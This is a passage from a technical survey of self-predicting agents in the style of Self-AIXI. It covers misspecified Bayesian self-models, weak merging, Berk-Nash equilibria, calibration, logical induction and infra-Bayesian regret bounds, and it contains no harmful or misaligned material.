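With six steps, the agent plans three profitable rounds before its self-model takes over, and this just makes up for the poor behaviour it expects afterwards. (For depths of two or more, the cautious policy in P needs a small change: once it has invested, it goes on investing. On-policy this makes no difference.)

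If the agent models itself and its environment separately, there is a simple bound for any self-model. Whatever happens after k steps contributes at most γ^k to the value, so each action the agent takes is within γ^k of the best one under ξ. If k never decreases, the discounted total of these losses is at most

γ^k / (1 − γ).

For γ = 0.9, planning to a depth of 66 steps brings the agent within 0.01 of AIXI's value. The argument doesn't depend on how accurate the self-model is or whether P contains π_S. Deep planning works here because it makes self-prediction unimportant, but it also brings back the search that Self-AIXI was meant to avoid.

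In the theorem of Meulemans and colleagues, containment makes the agent's beliefs accurate along its own path, and growing planning depth makes its actions nearly optimal given those beliefs. Neither corrects false beliefs about parts of the environment the agent never visits. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that, for any environment and any deterministic policy, some beliefs make the policy a best response and are never contradicted by the agent's experience. For example, an agent might believe that any departure from its routine would be catastrophic. Planning further ahead would only give it more reason to keep to its routine, whereas random exploration would show it that the belief is false.

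## What does Bayesian self-prediction guarantee when the policy is outside the class?

Even if P does not contain the agent's policy, the self-model ζ can still predict well if some policy in P behaves similarly to the agent. An inequality for log loss quantifies how much this similarity helps prediction, and it holds however the actions are generated.

### A bound for every action sequence

As before, Z(h) and Π(h) are the products of the probabilities that ζ and π give to the actions in a history h. For every π in P, the argument for dominance gives

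Z(h) ≥ ω(π) · Π(h).

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

log loss of ζ ≤ log loss of π + log(1/ω(π)).

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives this derivation for Bayesian mixtures in general. A policy with prior weight 1/1000 can beat ζ by at most 10 bits in total, however long the history is.

The bound compares ζ only with the policies in P, so it guarantees little if they all predict poorly. In the earlier prize environment, the agent alternated between left and right, while P contained only policies that go left with probability 3/4 and 1/4. The self-model predicted the agent's actions as well as the better of these two policies, but worse than a fair coin, which was not in P.

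Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, recommends choosing a class large enough to include the process that generates the data, because otherwise any combination of its predictors may be useless. This advice is harder for a self-predicting agent to follow, since enlarging the policy class P may change the agent's policy.

### How close is close enough?

Catt and colleagues suggest that Self-AIXI will still perform well if P contains a policy close to the optimal one, and leave the analysis to future work. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when the data come from another.

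The log-loss bound supports a weaker claim. How well ζ predicts depends on how close some policy in P is to π_S, which generates the actions and may be far from optimal. If some π in P has an expected extra loss of at most δ per step relative to π_S, then the average extra loss of ζ over n steps is at most δ + log(1/ω(π))/n. The second term vanishes as n grows.

To turn this into a statement about values, we can use Pinsker's inequality, which Leike also uses to relate log loss to forecasts. With natural logarithms, it limits the average total variation distance between the two forecasts of the next action to √(δ/2). A forecasting error k steps ahead changes a value by at most γ^k times the error. In a known environment, the agent's estimate of its own value is therefore wrong by at most

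√(δ/2) / (1 − γ)

on average in the long run. For γ = 0.9, an error below 0.05 requires δ to be at most 0.00005, or about one bit in 14,000 steps. This is a worst-case bound, but it shows that a policy can look close in log loss without being close enough to guarantee anything useful about values. The investment example adds a further warning, because there the agent estimated the value of its own behaviour correctly and still chose badly.

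### An agent that always plays a

In a mild case of a missing policy, the agent has two actions, a and b, and always plays a. P contains only coin-flip policies, which play a with a fixed probability strictly between 0 and 1. None of them dominates the agent's policy, because under each one the probability of an unbroken run of a's shrinks to zero as the run gets longer.

If the bias can be any such number, the prior is a density and ζ is an integral instead of a sum. A standard choice of density, the Jeffreys prior, leads to the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule:

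ζ(a | h) = (number of a's in h + 1/2) / (number of actions in h + 1).

After ten plays of a, the next one gets probability 10.5/11.

| Plays of a so far | Forecast that the next action is a | Total log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.955 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 4.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.99995 | 7.5 |

The total loss has no upper limit, but each tenfold increase in experience adds less than two bits. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) proves a general bound of this kind for mixtures with the same prior. With two alternatives, the extra loss over the best fixed weights grows like half the logarithm of the number of steps.

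A countable class, such as all coins with rational biases strictly between 0 and 1, behaves similarly. After 100 plays, the coin with bias 0.99 has lost 1.5 bits, so ζ has lost at most 1.5 bits plus the log of one over that coin's prior weight. For longer histories, a coin with a bias closer to 1 gives a better comparison.

ζ's forecasts of the infinite future never become accurate. The agent will certainly play action a forever, but ζ always gives this probability zero. Its forecasts over a fixed number of steps do converge to the truth. After 100 plays, ζ gives probability 0.95 to ten more a's in a row, and after 10,000 plays it gives 0.9995.

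This is enough for discounted values. After n plays, the self-model's error about the next action is 1/(2(n + 1)), and it shrinks with every further a. The error in the agent's estimate of its own value is therefore at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − γ)),

which is about 0.05 after 100 plays if γ is 0.9.

The result depends on a planning horizon that does not grow. Kim and Lee define the effective horizon as the number of steps after which the remaining rewards contribute at most a given small amount. With a constant γ, this horizon is the same at every step. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), then at every step t half of the remaining weight lies at step 2t or later. After n plays, however large n is, ζ assigns a probability of only about 0.71 to n more a's in a row, so its forecasts over the relevant horizon stop improving.

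The coin-flip class has an advantage over the class in the investment example, although that class contained the right policy. One unexpected investment ruled out the right policy in that example, whereas a single b after 100 a's lowers the coin-flip class's forecast of the next a only to 0.985. This forecast is right because the agent does go back to a, but it would be wrong for an agent whose behaviour changed after a b.

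### Weak merging

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer named this kind of convergence "weak merging" in 1994. It concerns forecasts one step ahead, and Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, contrast it with the merging of Blackwell and Dubins, which concerns the whole future. Accuracy one step ahead implies accuracy over any fixed number of steps.

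The difference shows up in the extra log loss of ζ compared with π_S. In the coin-flip example, the extra loss at each step goes to zero like 1/(2n) in natural units, but the sum of these terms grows without limit. Leike collects the conditions under which the different kinds of merging occur:

| Extra log loss of ζ compared with π_S | Forecasts that become accurate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The total stays bounded | The whole future | P contains π_S |
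| The loss at each new step goes to zero | Any fixed number of steps | Always a, with coin-flip policies |
| The average per step goes to zero | Any fixed number of steps, except at a vanishing fraction of times | An uncomputable bias, with all computable policies |
| The average per step stays positive | None guaranteed | Alternating actions, with coin-flip policies |

In the third row, the agent goes left at each step with the same probability r, which no program can compute. Its policy is outside the class of all computable policies, but the class contains coins with rational biases as close to r as we like. For any such coin, the average extra loss of ζ is at most the coin's expected extra loss per step plus a constant divided by n. The first term approaches zero as the coin's bias approaches r.

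Occasional bad forecasts can still recur forever at this level. Leike describes a predictor that assigns probability 1 to the right symbol at most steps, but only 1/2 at increasingly rare steps. Its average loss goes to zero, but its error at those rare steps stays at 1/2.

Some computable self-models also reach the third level for a large class of policies. Leike discusses a speed prior, which penalizes programs for running time as well as length. Its forecasts reach the third level for every process whose probabilities a program can approximate in polynomial time. The agent's own policy cannot always be such a process, because every computable self-model fails in some environment that rewards misprediction.

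### An agent that alternates

Suppose the agent instead plays a, b, a, b and so on, with the same coin-flip class and the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule. When the two counts are equal, ζ assigns each action probability 1/2. Otherwise a is one ahead and b comes next, and ζ assigns b slightly less than 1/2. The log loss is therefore at least one bit per step and totals about 104 bits over the first 100 steps, compared with 4.2 bits for the agent that always plays a.

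The log-loss bound does not distinguish the two agents, because ζ stays within a few bits of the best coin in both cases. For alternating actions, the best coin is the fair one, whose log loss is exactly 100 bits. Coin-flip policies ignore history, so none of them can represent this simple pattern, in which each action depends on the previous one.

Suppose the environment gives a reward of 1 whenever the action differs from the previous one and 0 otherwise. The agent has good reason to alternate, and its true return is 1. Its self-model eventually predicts a switch about half the time, so with γ = 0.9 it values switching now at about 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.55. If someone offered it 0.7 per step to stop playing, it would accept and lose 0.3 per step.

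A slightly larger class removes the problem. If the policies in P can use a different bias after an a than after a b, and ζ applies the same rule to each case separately, its total log loss over the first 100 alternating steps is only about 8 bits. The self-model then merges weakly with the alternating policy, although no policy in the class alternates with certainty.

### Improvement without containment

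The convergence proof for Self-AIXI began with an inequality that does not depend on P at all:

V^ζ_ξ(h) ≤ max_a Q^ζ_ξ(h, a) ≤ V^{π_S}_ξ(h).

The first step requires action values that update on the action being considered. The second holds because the agent makes the same kind of improvement at every later time step. Neither requires any of ζ's predictions to be correct. In the environment that rewards switching, the three values are about 0.5, 0.55 and 1. The agent does much better than its self-model because the self-model leaves out the improvements the agent will make later.

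The guarantee has two weaknesses. If ζ is a poor policy, another policy can be at least as good as ζ and still be poor. Also, all three values are calculated under the mixture environment ξ, so the inequality can fail in the true environment, even when M contains that environment.

For example, let left always give reward 0.5. Right always gives reward 0 in one environment, which has weight 0.9, and always gives reward 1 in the true environment, which has weight 0.1. P contains only the fair coin, and γ is 0.9.

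| | Under ξ | In the true environment |
|---|---|---|
| Value of acting according to ζ | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Value of the agent's own policy | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent values left at 0.32 and right at 0.28, so it goes left. Going left reveals nothing about right, so the weights never change and the agent goes left forever, earning less than it would have by acting at random.

AIXI would try right once. It would probably lose a little, but if right turned out to be better, it would keep choosing it, so trying right is worth 0.505, compared with 0.5 for staying left. Self-AIXI expects to choose between left and right at random afterwards, with equal probability, whatever it learns, so the information has no value to it.

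Adding the agent's present policy to P would not help, since a single agent's behaviour would stay the same. It would help to add a policy that tries right once and then repeats the better action. With prior weight 1/2, this policy raises the estimated value of going right first to 0.43, while the value of left stays at 0.32, so the agent explores as that policy does. The class therefore needs policies that use what the agent learns, which is a different requirement from containing the agent's own policy.

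### Where the posterior goes

Robert Berk showed in 1966 that when the class does not contain the true distribution, the Bayesian posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from that distribution. This result holds for independent observations under mild conditions.

The same thing happens to the alternating agent. If P contains three coins with biases 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 and equal prior weights, the fair coin loses 1 bit per step and each of the others loses about 1.21 on average. After 100 steps, the fair coin has almost 1.8 million times the weight of either of the others. The agent becomes practically certain that it acts like a fair coin, even though it alternates. A posterior weight near 1 therefore shows only that a policy fits better than the other candidates.

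Berk's data come from a fixed source. A self-predicting agent's data come from its own choices, which depend on its beliefs. Economists have studied this feedback for beliefs about the consequences of actions. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium by two conditions:

- Each player's strategy is optimal given the player's belief.
- Each player's belief is the best fit, in KL divergence, among those the player considers possible.

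The best fit depends on the players' strategies, because those determine what the players observe. Nash equilibrium and self-confirming equilibrium are special cases in which the players' models are correctly specified. Self-confirming equilibrium only requires beliefs to be right about what the players observe.

The definition also applies to an agent's beliefs about its own actions. Suppose an agent repeatedly plays the earlier two-step game, in which going right first earns 0.6, going left twice earns 1, and going left and then right earns nothing. P contains two coin-flip policies, one going left with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. When two actions tie, the agent repeats its last action.

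| Behaviour in every round | Best-fitting coin | Predicted chance of a second left | Best first action | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.9 | 0.9 | Left | 1 |
| Right, right | 0.1 | 0.1 | Right | 0.6 |

Both rows are consistent, and neither coin is the agent's policy. In the second row, the agent would go left again if it ever went left first. It never does, and each round of going right strengthens the belief that makes it go right. The equilibrium it reaches depends on its prior.

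Esponda and Pouzo also combine results on misspecified statistics and learning in games to show how players can learn their way to such equilibria. Their framework describes which beliefs and actions a misspecified agent may settle on, but even a best-fitting belief can lead to a poor choice.

### Experiments with computable approximations

In the experiments mentioned earlier, Catt and colleagues modified a program called MC-AIXI. It learns an environment model by context tree weighting (CTW), an efficient Bayesian mixture of models that predict each bit from a limited number of preceding bits. It then chooses actions by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures. Beyond the search tree, MC-AIXI chooses simulated actions uniformly at random. The new version, MC-Self-AIXI, instead predicts these actions with a second CTW model trained on the agent's own actions.

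Both agents ran once on each of five small tasks for 10,000 steps, with 500 simulations per step. They took a random action with probability 0.2 × 0.999^t at step t, which amounts to about 200 random actions in the whole run. The scores are average rewards per step over the last 2000 steps:

| Task | MC-AIXI | MC-Self-AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
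| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

With one run per task, we can't tell how much of any difference is due to chance. Catt and colleagues also point out that the original program can reach optimal performance with more data and computing time, so the experiment compares how quickly the agents learn.

The self-model's class almost certainly did not contain the agent's policy. Each candidate in a CTW mixture gives fixed probabilities that depend only on recent history. But the agent's choices came from random simulations with an environment model that kept changing, and its exploration rate depended on the step number.

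Once learning had stabilized, the agent may have nearly followed a simple rule based on recent observations. CTW could then have predicted it much as the coin-flip class predicts "always a", with small errors that keep shrinking. Weak merging would have been enough because both agents planned over a fixed horizon. The self-model's log loss would show whether CTW predicted the agent this well, but Catt and colleagues report only rewards.

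The experiment supports the claim that a learned model of an agent's own actions can guide its search better than random actions do. It does not test one-step planning, because MC-Self-AIXI still searches many steps ahead.

Kim and Lee compared MC-AIXI with AIQI-CTW, a computable version of their agent AIQI, on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid. AIQI-CTW uses CTW to predict returns instead of actions, and it does no tree search. They ran each experiment with eight random seeds and reported learning curves, without a table of final scores. AIQI-CTW did better on all three tasks under a limited computing budget, in large part because it chooses actions far more quickly. It ran for 100,000 steps and MC-AIXI for 10,000, and on the grid Kim and Lee cut MC-AIXI's simulations to 40 per step to save time.

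The settings were far from those in Kim and Lee's optimality theorem. To guarantee a value within 0.2 of the best possible when γ is 0.9, the theorem requires the following:

| Setting | Theorem | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of reward in each predicted return | At least 59 | 2 to 12 |
| Levels for rounding returns | At least 500 | 9 or 13 |
| Long-run exploration rate | At most 0.002 | 0.01 |
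| Extra steps between the returns used for training | At least 31 | 0 |

Kim and Lee explain that the extra steps are needed only for the proof. The grain-of-truth condition was probably not met either, because the distribution of returns changed as the agent learned and its exploration decreased, while under each candidate in the CTW mixture this distribution depends in a fixed way on recent history.

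## Can other learning methods do without a class that contains the agent?

A Bayesian self-model is of little use if every policy in P predicts the agent poorly. Other learning methods do not require any hypothesis to be exactly true. They are designed to produce forecasts that match observed frequencies, prices that no efficient trader can beat, hypotheses that are right about some features of the world, or hypotheses that pass recent tests.

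### Forecasts that match frequencies

A forecaster is calibrated if about 30% of the events it gives a 30% probability happen, and likewise for every other probability. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* describes how psychologists check this in practice. They sort a person's forecasts into ten bins and compare the forecasts in each bin with how often those events happened.

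Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), proved that a Bayesian forecaster always assigns prior probability 1 to being calibrated, but the forecaster can still be miscalibrated. In the environment that rewards the less expected action, the probability that the mixture of two coin-flip policies gave to left alternated between 1/2 and 5/8. The agent went left every time the forecast was 1/2 and never when it was 5/8.

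No prior avoids this problem, as Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed. Whenever the forecast is x, let the event happen with probability f(x), where

f(x) = x + 1/2 if x ≤ 1/2, and f(x) = 1 − x if x > 1/2.

Since f(x) never equals x, the frequency of the event among days with the same forecast approaches a number other than that forecast. The function must be discontinuous, because every continuous map from the interval to itself has a fixed point. Dawid replied with a simpler example, in which the event happens exactly when its forecast is below 1/2.

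Randomization avoids this problem. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who draws each forecast at random can come as close to calibration as desired on every sequence. This holds even if the opponent knows the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, as long as the opponent doesn't know the current draw.

One such method uses the forecasts 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For each forecast p, let D(p) be the sum of (outcome − p) over all the steps at which the forecaster announced p, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. D(0) cannot be negative and D(1) cannot be positive. So there is either a forecast with D(p) = 0, which the forecaster then uses, or a pair of neighbours p and p′ = p + 0.1 with D(p) > 0 and D(p′) < 0. In that case it draws one of the two, with

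probability of p = |D(p′)| / (D(p) + |D(p′)|).

This works because it limits the growth of the sum of the squares of all the D's. An event raises the positive D(p) if the forecaster drew p, and brings the negative D(p′) closer to zero if it drew p′. With these probabilities, the two effects on the sum cancel in expectation. The remaining change depends on the gap of 0.1 between the neighbours and not on the opponent's choice, apart from a term of at most 1 per step. In the long run, the expected size of D(p) divided by the number of steps is below 0.04 for every p, and a finer grid makes it smaller.

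The cancellation requires the outcome to be independent of the draw. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022), by Dean Foster and Sergiu Hart, states this condition as a requirement that the forecast and the decision be simultaneous. An agent that plans with its own forecast violates the condition because its action depends on the number drawn. The theorem would cover a self-predicting agent only if the agent ignored the draw when planning, in which case it would not be acting on its forecast.

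Foster and Hart address this by judging nearby forecasts together. Suppose a forecaster alternates between 0.49 and 0.51 against Dawid's opponent. The event happens after every 0.49 and never after 0.51, so each forecast is badly wrong on its own. Together they average 0.5, which matches how often the event happens. A deterministic forecaster can guarantee this smoothed form of calibration even if the opponent sees every forecast in advance. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) instead lets the forecaster name two nearby probabilities and scores whichever is closer to the outcome. This also works without randomization, and the error shrinks like 1/T over T steps instead of the usual 1/√T.

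Calibration is a much weaker requirement than accuracy. If it rains every other day, a constant forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated. *Calibeating* compares this forecast with that of a forecaster who is right every day, using the Brier score, which is the average squared error. The score is the sum of a calibration error and a term for how much outcomes vary among days with the same forecast. Both forecasters have zero calibration error, but the second term is 0.25 for the constant forecaster and 0 for the perfect one.

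The alternating agent with a coin-flip self-model is like the first forecaster. Its forecasts approach 1/2 and are calibrated once we pool nearby forecasts, yet it would accept 0.7 per step to give up a routine that earns 1. Calibration also applies only to forecasts that outcomes can test, so requiring it would not correct the agent that never invests because it wrongly expects to waste the investment.

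### A market in mathematical sentences

An agent's program and history determine its next action, but the agent does not know the action until it finishes computing it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies this kind of uncertainty, which also applies to distant digits of π and the outputs of slow programs.

Each day, a market sets a price between 0 and 1 dollar for a share in each sentence of a formal language, and this price is treated as the sentence's probability. The share is worth a dollar if the sentence is true. A theorem prover slowly publishes theorems as the days pass. A trader is a program that outputs a rule for buying and selling each day, in time polynomial in the day's number. The rule may depend on the prices, but only continuously.

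A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. Possible gains and losses are those under any assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems published so far. For example, if the market always priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader could buy one share a day and, once the theorem was published, gain 50 cents a day forever, having risked only a fixed sum. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader exploits.

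Garrabrant and colleagues construct a computable logical inductor. Their algorithm gives each trader on a growing list a limited budget and combines them into a single trader. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that prices exist at which the combined trader cannot profit, whatever the truth turns out to be. The algorithm searches for rational prices close enough to these that the combined trader's possible profit on day n is at most 2^−n.

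This does not conflict with Putnam's argument, because the inductor only has to learn patterns that polynomial-time traders can exploit. The inductor cannot run in polynomial time. If it did, a trader could compute the day's price in advance, and the continuity condition would no longer constrain the trader. The class of traders therefore does not contain the inductor, although the traders' rules can refer to its prices, much as a machine can query a reflective oracle without simulating it.

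### A sentence about its own price

For each day n, consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. If the price were below 79 cents on infinitely many days, those days' sentences would be true, and a trader could buy them and receive a dollar for each. If it were above 81 cents on infinitely many days, those days' sentences would be false, and a trader could profit by selling them. The same argument works for any margin, so the price converges to 80 cents.

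A suitable price exists each day because each trader's order must change continuously with the price. A trader who bought at any price below 80 cents and sold at 80 cents or more would profit whatever the market did. A permitted trader might instead buy one share at 79 cents, sell one at 81 and change its order steadily in between, so that it does nothing at 80 cents.

But the price can't stay at exactly 80 cents, because the sentence would then be false every day and a trader who sold one share a day would gain 80 cents each time. That trader's orders push the price slightly below 80 cents, which makes the sentence true and costs the seller 20 cents. The seller breaks even if the sentence is true on 80% of days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the frequency of true sentences gets arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often.

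A similar problem arises when a machine asks a reflective oracle whether it outputs 1 with probability above 0.8, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle solves this with real randomness, answering yes with probability 0.2. The inductor's prices are deterministic, so anyone with enough time can compute whether the price will fall just above or just below the threshold, but the side looks random to the traders. The oracle's solution is exact but uncomputable, while the inductor's is computable but approximate at every finite time.

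The result carries over to an agent that is rewarded for surprising its self-model. Let the self-model's forecast at step n be the inductor's price for "the agent goes left at step n", and reward left if the price is below 1/2 and right otherwise. An impatient agent that can compute the price always takes the rewarded action. If the formal theory can prove this, the forecast converges to 1/2, because the sentence is true exactly when its price is below 1/2. The log loss then approaches one bit per step, the least that any computable self-model can achieve when the agent always takes the action the self-model rated less likely. The agent itself remains deterministic, whereas with a reflective oracle its policy had to approach a fair coin.

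These guarantees can take a very long time to take effect. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable function can bound how long the prices of provable sentences take to approach 1, since a program could use such a bound to decide which sentences are provable. They also say that the algorithm does not make decisions. An agent that used it to compare actions would need sensible forecasts about actions it does not take. But once the theory has proved that the agent goes left, "the agent goes right" contradicts the theory, and anything follows from a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues list questions about such impossible cases as an open problem.

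### Agents that test promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid forecasting actions. In their theory, a hypothesis recommends an option in each decision problem and promises a reward for it. The agent chooses an option and estimates its reward, subject to two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
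- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendation. The total of rewards minus promises over these tests must fall without limit.

In one of their examples, the agent chooses between option A, which is worth 1/2, and option B, which is worth 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this same problem and 0 otherwise. If the agent knew it would choose A, it would choose B instead, because B would be worth 1. If it knew it would choose B, it would choose A instead, because B would be worth 0. So no agent can both know its own choice here and choose the better option.

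Under the two conditions, the agent learns to choose A. A hypothesis that recommends B and promises 1 gets 0 in every test. A hypothesis that recommends A and promises 1/2 always gets what it promises, so the agent's estimate can be below 1/2 only finitely often. By the first condition, the agent must then earn 1/2 on average, which it can do only by choosing A in all but a vanishing fraction of problems.

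Computable agents can meet both conditions for all hypotheses within a given time limit, even if the agent's own policy is not among them. But the agent considers only the reward in the current problem, so the theory does not cover giving up reward now to get more later. Tests may also have to continue forever. And when two such agents play each other, they can settle on any outcome that gives each at least what it could guarantee itself, so the theory often does not predict which one.

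### Hypotheses that are only partly true

A complicated process may have some simple features. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) describes such features with convex sets of probability distributions. For example, one set contains every distribution in which every second bit repeats the bit before it, with no restriction on the other bits. Such a set is an incomplete model, and it is true if it contains the actual distribution.

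For any countable list of incomplete models, Kosoy constructs a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every true model on the list. The method is again a betting market, in which each model has gamblers whose bets are profitable if it is true. The theorem of Kakutani, Fan and Glicksberg guarantees that there are forecasts at which the gamblers together make no net profit. This convergence is weaker than Bayesian merging because it need not cover the whole infinite future equally, and one has to choose beforehand how much weight to give the forecasts for each later time.

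The theorem allows the actual distribution to depend on the forecasts, so it also applies to a process designed to make them wrong. Suppose an impatient agent gets a reward for surprising its self-model at odd steps and for repeating its last action at even steps. If the list includes the model "every even step repeats the one before", the forecaster learns this pattern, even though no model on the list describes the odd steps.

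To act on an incomplete model, an agent needs a way to value an action whose reward the model leaves open. Kosoy and Alexander Appel use the worst case, in a broader theory they call infra-Bayesianism. If h(x) is the set of distributions over outcomes that hypothesis h allows after action x, then

v_h(x) = the lowest expected reward over all distributions in h(x),

V_h = the highest v_h(x) over all actions x.

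The learner knows the class of hypotheses but not which one is true. Its regret over T rounds is T · V_h minus its expected total reward, where h is the true hypothesis. If the regret grows more slowly than T, the average reward eventually reaches at least V_h.

If a safe action always gives a reward of 0.6, and a risky one gives anything from 0.3 to 0.9, whichever an opponent chooses, V_h is 0.6. Several hypotheses can be true at once. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that a learner with low regret for the whole class does about as well as the best guarantee among the true ones. So if the class also contains the true hypothesis that the risky action gives at least 0.8, the learner must eventually average at least 0.8. If the class contains only vague hypotheses, the guarantee may be weak.

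Kosoy introduced this kind of learning problem in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) and gave a regret bound proportional to √T for a large class. Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to tasks in repeated episodes. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, they bound the regret over T episodes by H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. The previous bound grew like T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, √T is 1000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient.

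Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found an efficient algorithm for a special case. Actions and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is linear in both, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the action to the average outcome. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of actions and average outcomes seen so far.
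2. It scores each action by the lowest value, over all outcomes, of the reward plus a penalty for unfamiliar outcomes. The penalty keeps unfamiliar bad outcomes from lowering the score much, so the algorithm is optimistic about what it has not seen.
3. It repeats the action with the highest score until the average outcome is too unfamiliar, then enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again.

There are about log T enlargements. Each stretch between them adds at most about √T to the regret, plus roughly 1/√T per round, so the total regret is about √T up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak had mostly proved a bound of T^(2/3), and the AI model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to √T.

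Small changes make the problem intractable. If the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional counterpart) instead of a ball, finding the best action is NP-hard even when the learner knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give a case where planning with a known hypothesis is easy but learning is hard.

Partial hypotheses suit an environment that contains other agents, because a set of distributions can leave those agents' choices open. Worst-case reasoning is less attractive when applied to the agent's own later choices. In the investment example, an agent that did not know whether it would collect would have to assume that it wouldn't. Investing would then be worth 0, so the agent would always play safe. Appel and Kosoy's treatment of episodes avoids this problem because the agent chooses a whole policy for each episode in a single decision. If each two-step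 round is an episode, "invest, then collect" is one of the options, and the agent can learn that it is the best. The agent doesn't need to predict its own choices within an episode because it has already committed to a policy.

### Hypotheses that last until they fail

When several agents learn at once, "the act of learning changes the thing to be learned" (Young 2016, *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*). In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, Foster and Young (2003) study players who each hold one hypothesis at a time about their opponents' strategies. Each player plays a nearly best reply to its hypothesis, frequently tests the hypothesis against recent actions, and adopts a new one if a test fails.

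In Matching Pennies, for example, each player can choose from a grid of hypotheses about the probability that the other player chooses heads. As a player's hypothesis goes from 0.45 to 0.55, its own probability of heads rises steadily from 0 to 1 if it is the matching player, and falls steadily from 1 to 0 if it is the opponent. Under its own hypothesis, each player's expected payoff is at most 0.0125 per round below that of the best reply. Each test covers 100 rounds, and a hypothesis fails if the other player's frequency of heads differs from it by more than 0.15.

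If the matching player's hypothesis is 0.7 and the opponent's is 0.5, the matching player always chooses heads and the opponent chooses heads half the time. Both hypotheses soon fail, and both players draw new ones at random. This continues until both happen to draw hypotheses near 1/2. Each then plays heads about half the time, and the hypotheses pass. A correct hypothesis of 1/2 still fails about one test in 560 by chance, which starts the search again. With tests of 400 rounds, it fails fewer than one test in a hundred million.

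For repeated games in general, Foster and Young prove that the players' strategies form an ε-equilibrium at least a fraction 1 − ε of the time. The players need no prior knowledge of each other's strategies or payoffs. Foster and Young's earlier impossibility theorem does not apply because these players randomize whenever two actions are nearly equal in value, not only when they are exactly equal.

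For long stretches, the strategies are also close to subgame perfect, meaning nearly optimal even after histories that play does not reach. Forecasts can converge along the actual history without ensuring this. However, the search for hypotheses is largely random. If each hypothesis consisted of ten probabilities, and each had to fall within a range of width 0.04, a random draw would succeed about once in 10^14 attempts.

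*Learning With Episodic Hypothesis Testing In General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) adds a second reason to change hypotheses. Players also explore at random, less often when their payoff is higher. Play converges to a selected subset of approximate Nash equilibria. A similar rule might help a self-predicting agent. In the game where the agent can settle for 0.6 because it has never learned that it would follow up on a first left, its belief passes every test, and only exploration would reveal the reward of 1.

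### Forecasters and agents

These guarantees differ in whether anyone acts on the forecasts, and in what the forecasts are about.

| Method | What it forecasts | Does the proof cover acting on the forecasts? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized calibration | Any sequence of events | No |
| Smooth calibration | Events, or other players' actions | Yes, in repeated games |
| Logical induction | Sentences, including some about its own prices | No |
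| Testing promises | The reward from the agent's current choice | Yes, for immediate rewards |
| Kosoy's incomplete models | Any sequence of observations | No |
| Robust bandits | Outcomes of the agent's actions | Yes |
| Hypothesis testing | Other players' strategies | Yes, in repeated games |

A passive forecaster can predict an agent that reacts to its forecasts, as long as the forecaster's theorem allows events to depend on those forecasts. The theorems for smooth calibration, logical induction and Kosoy's incomplete models all allow this, but they concern only the quality of the forecasts and do not show that an agent using them would choose well. The results for acting agents bound rewards or losses, but those agents forecast rewards, outcomes or other players. None of these results covers an agent that, like Self-AIXI, forecasts its own later actions and plans with those forecasts.
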